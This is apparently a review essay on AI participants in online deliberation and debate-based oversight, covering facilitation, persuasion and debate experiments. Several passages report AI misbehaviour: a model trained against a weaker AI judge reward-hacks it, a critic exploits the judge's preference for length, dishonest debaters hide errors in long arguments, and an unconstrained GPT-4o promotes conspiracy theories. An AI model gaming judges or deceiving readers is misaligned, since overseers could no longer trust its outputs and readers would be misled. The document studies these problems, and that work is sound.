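# Disclosed AI participants in deliberation forums: when they improve human reasoning

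## What AI participants do in a forum, and how better reasoning is measured

Some online discussions now include an AI system that posts messages alongside the human participants. It may argue a case, raise objections, summarise what others have written or draft a text for the group. The AI is a disclosed participant if people know which messages come from it.

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built ArgumentBot to compare a running discussion with a list of arguments drawn from 66 experts and post one that was missing. In one small group chat in October 2024, three members were discussing whether health care should use AI. Hubbard was in favor because it could make data analysis quicker. Morales saw risks, Rhoades named bias as one, and Hubbard replied that better data would fix that. The bot, under the name Alex, then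 raised an argument nobody had mentioned, asking whether they had considered reliability, since human limitations do not affect an AI's performance. Its tag in that chat read only "Moderator". In a later experiment, some groups saw "AI Moderator" or "AI Participant" instead.

The group now had one more argument to consider. It is much harder to establish whether any of them then reasoned better about AI in hospitals, and the answer depends on the AI's role and on what a researcher counts as better reasoning.

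### The roles an AI can take

Some AI participants argue for an answer. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. In a consultancy, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and the person hears no opposing argument.

A facilitator guides the discussion without defending an answer of its own. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three a hiring decision and had GPT-5 follow the chat. After each new message, the model considered posting a summary, a nudge to someone who had gone quiet, or an objection. It scored each option from 0 to 100 for how much it would help, and posted only if the best score passed 70. When it objected, it acted as a devil's advocate, a participant whose job is to argue against whatever the group is settling on. ArgumentBot is also a facilitator,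 though its role is narrow.

A private preparation partner works with each person before the group meets. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them separate what they knew about a policy from what they were assuming, and asked them how an opponent might reason. They then talked in groups of three without the chatbot. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) divides such one-to-one help into an epistemic assistant, which helps people learn about the topic and test their assumptions, and a deliberative coach, which helps them put their own view into words. This distinction matters for measurement because people have little to defer to when a coach supplies no facts.

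An AI can also write group statements, which are meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. The Habermas Machine, an earlier system from several of the same researchers, drafts candidate statements from the members' written opinions and predicts how each member would rank them. It then returns the winner of this simulated election for the members to criticise. A human mediator could also work from these drafts.

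### What "disclosed" can mean

Labelling a chatbot as AI is the simplest form of disclosure, but it doesn't tell people what the chatbot has been instructed to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested one persuasive chatbot (running gpt-5.6-terra) on 1,500 British adults and varied only what people learned about it. Some saw no label. Others saw a card and a banner marking the content as AI-generated. The rest saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. Only this fuller disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. The law mostly concerns the basic label. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI.

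The fuller card combines disclosures that a forum could make separately. Stating the AI's purpose lets people know what it is for. A devil's advocate probably needs this more than most participants do, since readers who see only "AI" may mistake a routine objection for a considered verdict. Publishing the AI's instruction goes further and lets people read the wording that steers the system. Both disclosures are reliable only if the operator is honest, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A forum can also name the model. Most readers could do little with the name, but a moderator could use it to look up the model's accuracy and to notice when the operator has switched models.

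### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Persuasion is the movement of people's stated views towards the position the AI argued for. The unlabelled chatbot in the British experiment raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. That figure does not measure whether the policies deserved the support.

Agreement means that the members of a group end up closer together in their views, or endorse the same text. The Habermas Machine aims at agreement, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that its original design set aside the quality of the information behind the opinions. Some measures that appear to test only accuracy also depend on agreement. Córdova and colleagues used a hidden-profile hiring task, in which members can identify the best candidate only by pooling facts that each holds alone. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose that candidate. By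 this standard, 15 of 46 groups succeeded without the AI, and 26 of 46 succeeded with each of two versions of it. But the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate, right or wrong, were also more than four times as high with the AI. Because a group with two correct members counted as a failure, part of the rise in success may come from a third member going along with the other two. That would still be useful to a hiring committee, but it is a smaller achievement than getting three people to work out who was best.

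Satisfaction covers everything people report about the experience, such as whether the AI was helpful, fair or informative. It is easy to collect but can be a misleading measure of reasoning, as the next experiment illustrates.

Belief accuracy is how often, or how closely, people's stated beliefs match a known correct answer. It is the first of the five outcomes to measure correctness. The last outcome is reasoning that persists without the AI, measured by how well people handle a question they have had no help with.

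### Why a fair test assigns sides at random

Suppose an AI can persuade 20 people in every 100 of whatever it argues, through fluency alone. If it always argues the true side, 20 people in every 100 move from a wrong belief to a right one, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the AI teaches well. If a coin toss decides which side it argues, the AI moves people towards the truth on half the questions and moves as many away on the other half, so the average gain is zero. When sides are assigned this way, any average gain in accuracy comes from the part of an AI's influence that depends on being right.

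Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these two effects was well within chance. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. If the experiment had tested only debunking, its result would have looked like straightforward education. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theories as more informative than the one that debunked them, and its arguments as stronger.

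The two effects were not fully symmetric. Shifts of 40 points or more were over twice as common among people who heard the debunking case (16% against 7%). When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the effect of promotion fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of debunking held at 11.0. Most of truth's advantage in that condition came from the constraint on the AI, and little came from readers' own ability to tell true claims from false ones.

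Assigning the AI's side by coin toss tests whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones when this AI takes part. People have only that ability to protect them when the operator is wrong about which side is true. Operators are sometimes wrong, and on the questions people most want to discuss, they often cannot know. The test may understate how much an honest AI would help readers, because no sensible forum would order its AI to argue for falsehoods.

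### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of questions a person gets right. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in each of a set of answers, about 70% of those answers should be correct. A person can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, if half of a set of statements are true, someone who gives each one a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell which statements are true.

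The Brier score combines them. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who is 90% confident in an answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, whether the answers are right or wrong.

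The score penalizes confident errors heavily. A person who always says 90% and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09, which is very good. If the same person is right only six times in ten, the average is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Saying 60% each time would have lowered the average to 0.24 with the same answers. Anyone who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%.

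When an AI argues a case, a measure of human reasoning needs to include people's confidence as well as how often they are right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used the Brier score, which reflects both. Human judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate between two AIs, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges who heard a single adviser became less accurate even as their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, the largest rise of any format with one judge.

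### When nobody knows the right answer

Most forum topics have no agreed correct answer to check responses against. For example, whether a city should ban cars from its centre depends partly on what people value, so researchers can't use a Brier score to grade the responses. They use proxies for better reasoning instead.

Researchers can measure reasoning by counting arguments. Vuk and colleagues checked each participant's messages against their experts' list of arguments. The number of distinct arguments rose when ArgumentBot was present, even though people in several conditions found the discussion less representative. The count is objective, but a silly argument counts as much as a decisive one, and so does one that a participant merely took from the bot.

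Researchers can rate the discussion. The Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists devised for parliamentary debates, scores how fully speakers justify their claims, whether they appeal to more than their own interests, how much respect they show for groups, other people's demands and counterarguments, and whether they try to build consensus. Li and colleagues adapted the index to online chat, replacing its dimension for participation in parliament with one for engagement in the conversation, and used a language model, gemma-4-31b-it, to do the scoring. The same model had played the preparation partner, so its scores could conceivably be biased towards the kind of talk it had encouraged, although the team compared them with a second model's scores and had people check 108 messages. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*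 (2025) lists other scales, including AQuA, which combines twenty dimensions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups made up entirely of AIs averaged 2.939 on AQuA, against 2.980 for a human reference group. If language models talking to each other can score that well, the scale describes how a discussion reads and cannot establish that anybody's beliefs improved.

A more demanding measure is how well people can state the other side's reasons. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, had vegans and meat-eaters, Leavers and Remainers, and supporters and opponents of Covid vaccines write the reasons their opponents would give. Real opponents then rated those reasons. A writer passed if opponents agreed with the writer's reasons at least as much as with reasons from people who held the view. This comes close to testing steelmanning, which means stating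 the strongest fair version of a position one does not hold. The test is harder to fake than a questionnaire about open-mindedness, since few people will describe themselves as closed-minded. But it measures only how well people understand their opponents, and a person can understand them very well and still be wrong.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard for judging conversations with AI. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. The team had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about topics from four such polls. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans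 closer together, but the chats did not. The match in direction is reassuring about bias, but as Hewitt and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how people came to change their opinions.

### Deferring to an accurate AI, or reasoning better

Even where an answer key exists, higher accuracy can come from better reasoning or from deferring to the AI. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered 55% of questions correctly on their own and 71% after consulting an AI that scored 75% by itself. Copying all of the AI's answers would have raised their score to 75%, so deference could account for the entire gain. Copying an accurate source is often sensible, but it helps only while the source is present and right, and forum members who all copy the same source have no way to notice when it is wrong.

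Some designs rule out deference. The facilitator in the hiring experiment had no access to the candidates' ratings, so no group could get the answer by trusting it. Where the AI does have an answer, the simplest check for deference is to ask people a related question that it has not discussed. If a chatbot has convinced someone that a news photograph is fake because its shadows fall in two directions, a researcher can show that person another photograph with the same fault. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, ran a similar test with 80 people, using pairs of headlines and images. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% in conversation with the AI, then returned to 60% on new pairs without it.

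A stricter check adds time. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, asks for new claims, after a delay, without the AI, and against a comparison group:

transfer effect = later accuracy after practice with the AI − later accuracy after the comparison activity

Whether an AI seems to improve reasoning depends largely on the comparison group. Suppose everyone starts at 60%, and a month later people who practised with the AI judge 64% of new claims correctly, people who practised alone judge 70%, and people who did not practise at all are still at 60%. Practising with the AI then taught people something, but they scored six points lower than those who practised alone, which is the obvious alternative.

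Published experiments rarely meet all of these conditions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they used GPT-4o. Accuracy rose by 21% while the AI was helping, but unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. The study had no group without the AI, as Trattner notes, so boredom or harder items could explain some of that fall. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) did have a comparison group. In its second experiment, people worked on fractions with or without GPT-5 and then did three more problems alone. Those who had been given the AI solved 71% of these problems, and the others solved 77%. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%. Those who said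 they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the better results, and the test came only minutes after the AI was removed.

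## Theory: why argument can lead a group to the truth, and why it can fail

Readers can check an argument instead of simply accepting or rejecting an AI's answer. Much of the case for AI participants depends on how well readers do this checking.

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue that people reason well. According to their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade each other and judge each other's arguments. Helping a solitary thinker find the truth was a lesser benefit. If so, people should reason differently when they produce arguments than when they judge them. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for points against their own view, so people producing arguments should show confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for support. Listeners gain from true information and lose when a speaker misleads them, so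 they should be more demanding. When people who disagree talk to each other, each presents a one-sided case to listeners who have a motive to find its flaws.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this asymmetry by asking people to write arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluate what looked like other people's arguments about the same problems. One of these arguments was their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected it, and they did so more often when their answer had been invalid.

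In an older experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, students who would be affected by a new exam found strong arguments for it much more persuasive than weak ones. A peer commentary printed with their article called this circular, because the researchers had no independent standard of strength and had chosen arguments that pretests had shown to be strong or weak. Logic problems help answer this objection because the validity of an answer does not depend on whether anyone finds it persuasive.

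The most striking evidence that argument can lead a group to the truth comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people solve it alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that groups have reached 80%. Voting can't explain this improvement, because if five people each have a 10% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right less than 1% of the time. Psychologists call the pattern "truth wins", meaning that one member who understands the problem can convince the rest. But this doesn't fully explain the 80% either, since only 41% of such groups would contain anyone who started with the right answer. Some groups probably pieced the answer together from partly correct attempts, which Mercier and Sperber say is common.

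Transcripts suggest that the others were persuaded by argument rather than deferring to whoever sounded surest, because most people changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, also gave individuals arguments against their answers, and many switched to the correct one even though there was no confident group member to follow.

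Groups most reliably reach the right answer when somebody can prove it. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* (2022) ties this effect to problems on which people share a system, such as arithmetic, for demonstrating that an answer is right. The gains are smaller even on some logic problems. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024), groups were only modestly better than individuals at judging whether conclusions followed from premises.

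Claims discussed in forums are usually even harder to prove. In *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026), 111 students rated the truth of two false and two true news stories before and after either discussing them in threes for six minutes or writing down their reasoning alone. Their accuracy on the false stories, scored on a six-point scale, rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. It rose from 3.88 to 4.08 after solitary writing, a change that could be due to chance. Accuracy on the true stories did not improve. With so few stories, it is hard to know whether discussion made the students better at telling true stories from false ones or just more suspicious.

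### Facts that never reach the discussion

Discussion can also help by combining facts that different members hold. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing a site for a clinic. All three know that the south site has cheap land, a bus stop and parking, and that the north site is near a school. Only Ana knows that the north site is outside the flood zone, only Ben knows that the building there needs no repairs, and only Chloe knows that its owner would agree to a long lease. If every advantage matters equally, all three arrive preferring the south, because each knows of three advantages for it and two for the north. But together they know of four advantages for the north, so it is the better site.

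This is a hidden profile, and many groups fail to solve it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, ran the founding experiment with candidates in place of sites. Groups whose members all had every fact chose the better candidate 83% of the time, so the comparison was not especially hard. Groups did worse when the facts were scattered among their members. Stasser and Titus proposed that discussion then favours facts that members already share and facts that support what they already prefer.

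The first tendency can arise without bad faith. Suppose each member of a group of three independently has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact all three know will come up 78% of the time, and a fact only one knows will come up 40% of the time. In a group of ten, a fact everyone knows is almost certain to come up, while a fact only one person knows still has a 40% chance. Adding members doesn't make that fact more likely to come up unless they know it too.

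The second tendency makes things worse because Ana, who prefers the south site, may not think the flood zone is worth raising. Memory can add to the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes write in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that groups can fail because people have too much to remember and because they better recall whatever favours their initial choice.

The quality of a group's decision can depend heavily on which facts it discusses. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. An AI that faithfully summarises a conversation might therefore do little good if the conversation has covered only common knowledge. Asking each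 member what they know that nobody has mentioned seems more promising. Telling a group that its problem has a solution, if it does, may also help. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, reasoned that people overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe there is a demonstrably correct answer.

Early agreement can keep a group from starting the search. If Ana, Ben and Chloe open by saying which site they prefer, they will find that they all prefer the south. Their preferences rest largely on the same three facts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Córdova and colleagues count early agreement among the main causes of failure in such tasks, along with overload and unequal participation, and their AI sent devil's advocate messages to counter it.

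Members of like-minded groups often leave a discussion with a stronger version of the view they brought to it, a related problem known as group polarisation. Mercier and Sperber argue that this happens because members all give arguments for the same side and nobody has a reason to attack them, so everyone leaves with more support for what they already thought. They do not think discussion polarises people in general, since groups whose members disagree at the outset often move closer together. If this explanation is right, an AI that raises objections should be more useful in a forum where everyone agrees than in one where members already challenge each other's arguments.

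### Debate between AIs

An AI could also supply the disagreement directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The debaters take turns making short statements, and training rewards the one the judge thinks said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

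Their simplest example is about where to go on vacation. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person only had to recognise the passport problem and its solution when an AI raised them, rather than think of them unaided.

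Another example from Irving and colleagues, with numbers added here, shows how a judge can settle a question too large to check directly. Suppose one debater claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to 80,000, at least one of them must be false. The opponent picks a false one, the first debater gives counts for each half of that range, and they repeat the process. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can decide a much larger class of problems than the same judge could by checking a single AI's answer.

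They also tried a small version in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Without that commitment, accuracy was 74.4%. A forum could copy both constraints by requiring its AIs to quote sources that readers can open, and to state their claim at the start and stick to it.

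Other parts of the proposal suit a forum less well. A debater that abandons its first suggestion for a better one loses, which makes sense as a training rule but sets a poor example for people who are supposed to be learning from each other. The theory also describes AIs trained to play nearly as well as possible, whereas a forum operator will probably instruct an ordinary chatbot to take a side. And the original game lets both AIs defend the same answer, which assigned sides rule out.

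### Flaws that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because the opponent knows which half of the range contains the false count. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that real debaters often lack this kind of knowledge. In their debates on physics questions, with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

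Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that a quick test proves to be composite, although finding its factors is impractical. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because there are none below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but cannot say which. Splitting the claims further does not help, because the honest debater still cannot identify the false one. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof behind the quick test contains an error, without saying where. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably recognize the dishonest argument in this case, but they could not find a reliable way to tell the physics arguments apart.

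A judge who checks a few steps will not do much better. If one step in a hundred is wrong, checking ten at random will find it only one time in ten. Even when a long argument is honest, a judge who is 99% sure of each of its hundred steps, and treats their errors as independent, should be only 37% sure that all of them are right. An expert may know the answer from long experience and still be unable to break it into steps that a layperson could follow.

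Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial fix. The first debater breaks its claim into smaller ones. The second estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and no longer has to locate the flaw. The first must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw, the second wins, so the first no longer benefits from hiding one. They prove that an honest second debater can win on average without using much more computation than its opponent. However, the method rejects true arguments whose conclusions would change if the probabilities of their parts shifted slightly. The main theorem in an earlier version defined this sensitivity incorrectly, and three members of the team found and repaired the error. The repaired theorem still assumes idealised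 debaters, but it suggests that a human forum might ask critics how confident they are in each step, as well as where the mistake is.

### Debaters that learn what a judge gets wrong

Judges are fallible even when arguments are short. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If an AI opens with a falsehood that the reader accepts, its opponent may be unable to change the reader's mind. Training can make such problems worse, because an AI rewarded for winning will learn any habit that helps it win, including habits that have nothing to do with truth.

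In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI as the judge. When the model only presented solutions, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the model was trained using the known correct answers.

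In early runs, though, the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. Their judge was an AI, and people may have different weaknesses. But a forum that tunes its AI on readers' upvotes is running a similar process, and it would have no answer key for checking whether the comments readers upvote are accurate.

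### The arithmetic of shared error

Another danger in a large forum is that an AI could lead many people to make the same mistake. Suppose each member answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and the group decides by majority vote. If the members err independently, a group of five will decide correctly about 68% of the time and a group of 101 about 98% of the time, because the mistakes in a large group mostly cancel out.

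If everyone copies one AI that is right 80% of the time, both groups will also be right 80% of the time. That is a gain of 12 percentage points for the group of five and a loss of 18 for the group of 101. The break-even point is about 17 people, so copying an AI that is clearly more accurate than every member can still make a fairly small forum less accurate.

People rarely copy the AI on every question. To see how much copying matters, suppose each member has some chance of copying it on a given question and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's.

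| Chance that each member copies the AI | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 98% |
| 10% | 71% | 96% |
| 30% | 76% | 81% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the large group, most of the loss in accuracy has occurred by the time 30% of members copy the AI. When the AI is wrong, the independent members have to outvote the copiers, and in a large group they usually can if fewer than about one in six members copy. Real members also share newspapers, friends and assumptions, so their errors are partly linked even without an AI. A real group of 101 would therefore start with accuracy below 98%, and copying would reduce it by less.

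It also matters whether members are equally skilled. If one expert who is right 90% of the time votes with four people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right only 72% of the time. The group would do better to listen to the expert, which discussion allows but a simple vote does not. If members are worse than chance, larger groups are less accurate. When each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Both groups would do better by copying the AI.

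With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among the other options. If 40% of a large forum choose the right option and the rest split evenly between two wrong ones, the right option will usually win. But it will lose if an AI persuades the other 60% to choose the same wrong option.

Several AIs could reduce the danger if they make different mistakes. If five AIs are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Five copies that always give the same answer would still be right 80% of the time.

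Panels made up entirely of AIs provide some evidence for this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, researchers gave AI judges true or false starting beliefs, showed them a debate and then had them discuss it. In mixed panels of seven, drawn from five models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during the discussion. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 51% to 48%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Among the copies, outnumbered judges who began with the true belief abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who began with the false belief switched to the true one only 8.6% of the time. This fits poorly with the premise that lies are harder to defend. The corresponding figures in the mixed panels were 11.1% and 27.8%, which fit the premise much better. However, the mixed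 judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the variety of models may not explain all of the difference.

### What experiments with people should find

If a critic makes errors easier to spot, people should reach more accurate conclusions with two opposed AIs than with one AI arguing alone. The advantage should be greatest when readers can settle the dispute by checking a quotation or a fact, and it should shrink as the arguments get longer. Theory does not determine how large the advantage will be, or whether there will be one. The proof in *AI safety via debate* implies that judges need some minimum level of skill, and Irving and colleagues leave open whether people have it.

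An AI that helps with the process of a discussion should be useful even when it does not know the answer, as in the hiring experiment. It should help mainly by bringing out facts that only one member knows, so most of the benefit should disappear when all members know the same things. If it does not, the AI may be helping in another way, such as by getting people to weigh the facts more carefully, or it may just be pushing them to agree.

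Varied AIs should do better than copies of one AI, but probably by less than the jump from 80% to 94%, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may fail on the same questions. Researchers would have to measure how often they do, and how often people copy an AI's answer without checking its argument. The rate of copying largely determines where a forum falls in the table above.

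All of these predictions apply to questions with a right answer, such as whether a car ban would reduce shops' sales, and not to value judgments, such as how large a drop in sales is worth accepting for cleaner air.

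## Experiments in which two AIs argue and a person judges

If lies are harder to defend than to refute, people should reach the right answer more often after hearing two AIs argue opposite sides than after hearing only one AI. At least four experiments have tested this with AI debaters and human judges. In three of them, people judged more accurately after a debate, but partly because the AI arguing alone was told to defend a wrong answer half the time.

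### How a debate and a consultancy run

The judge first chooses between two answers and rates their confidence, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then assigns one answer to each of two copies of the same AI model, and each copy has to defend its answer regardless of what it would otherwise have said. The copies argue for a fixed number of rounds, usually three, and in some versions the judge can question them between rounds. The judge then chooses again and gives a new confidence rating. Comparing the two choices separates the effect of the debate from what the judge already knew.

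One debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One AI argued that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The other argued that the country paid for research and then dropped the idea as unviable. The first AI pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the second replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Judges read three rounds of debate, with up to 100 words a turn, and were told not to look anything up.

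The researchers counted the first statement as correct. But the AI defending it also dated the ban to 1973, three years before Concorde carried paying passengers, so a careful judge had some reason to doubt that there was an "existing market". The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single AI and a coin toss decides whether it defends the right answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses this design to represent a worst case of training AI on human approval, where a model could learn to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. Consultancy is therefore a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat, and a sensible forum would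 not use a single AI this way.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

In the first experiments, debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters had the whole story, while judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies with a person.

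The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at making false claims convincing. Judges did better when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), probably because they could spot its false claims.

Some of the judges' mistakes after human debates look avoidable. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing their mind, so the debaters could not answer the judge's latest reasoning. A forum could guard against this by asking readers to wait for a reply before they vote.

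In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a selection step kept the most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting them question the debaters made no difference. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised accuracy, while more persuasive consultants lowered it.

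These judges could rely on quotations that the software had matched to the text. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Similarly, an AI in a forum could misquote a study behind a paywall.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics and science questions that the judge could see in full. All the judges were AIs. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. On those tasks, judges who were given the article did best of all. On the other tasks, debate helped little or not at all.

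This suggests that a link to the source would serve a forum better than a debate about it. But people read more slowly than AI judges, and many will not open a long report. The human debates in the story experiment revealed only about 3.5% of each story on average. Picking out the few passages that bear on a question helps readers, though this is not the same as helping them reason better about evidence they already have.

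### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) moved from the plots of obscure science fiction stories to COVID-19, a subject on which people already had plenty of opinions. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics as judges. They assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Judges could ask questions, and a session took about eleven minutes.

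There were 448 sessions in each format. The figures show the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Gap between formats afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points |

The 15.2 points are the gap between mainstream judges' accuracy after debate and after consultancy, although the paper's abstract presents them as an improvement. Debate improved these judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, and most of the remaining gap arose because consultancy reduced it by 7.5. Sceptics gained about as much from debate (7.0 points), but they also gained 5.0 from consultancy, and the 4.7-point gap between their final scores in the two formats was not statistically significant. The difference between the two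 groups' gaps was not significant either (p = 0.13), so the experiment doesn't establish that debate suits one group better than the other. The sessions also came from only 68 people, most of whom judged several claims, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of sessions with separate judges would be.

For the mainstream judges, debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from causing fewer new mistakes. These judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of sessions in both formats, but they switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates.

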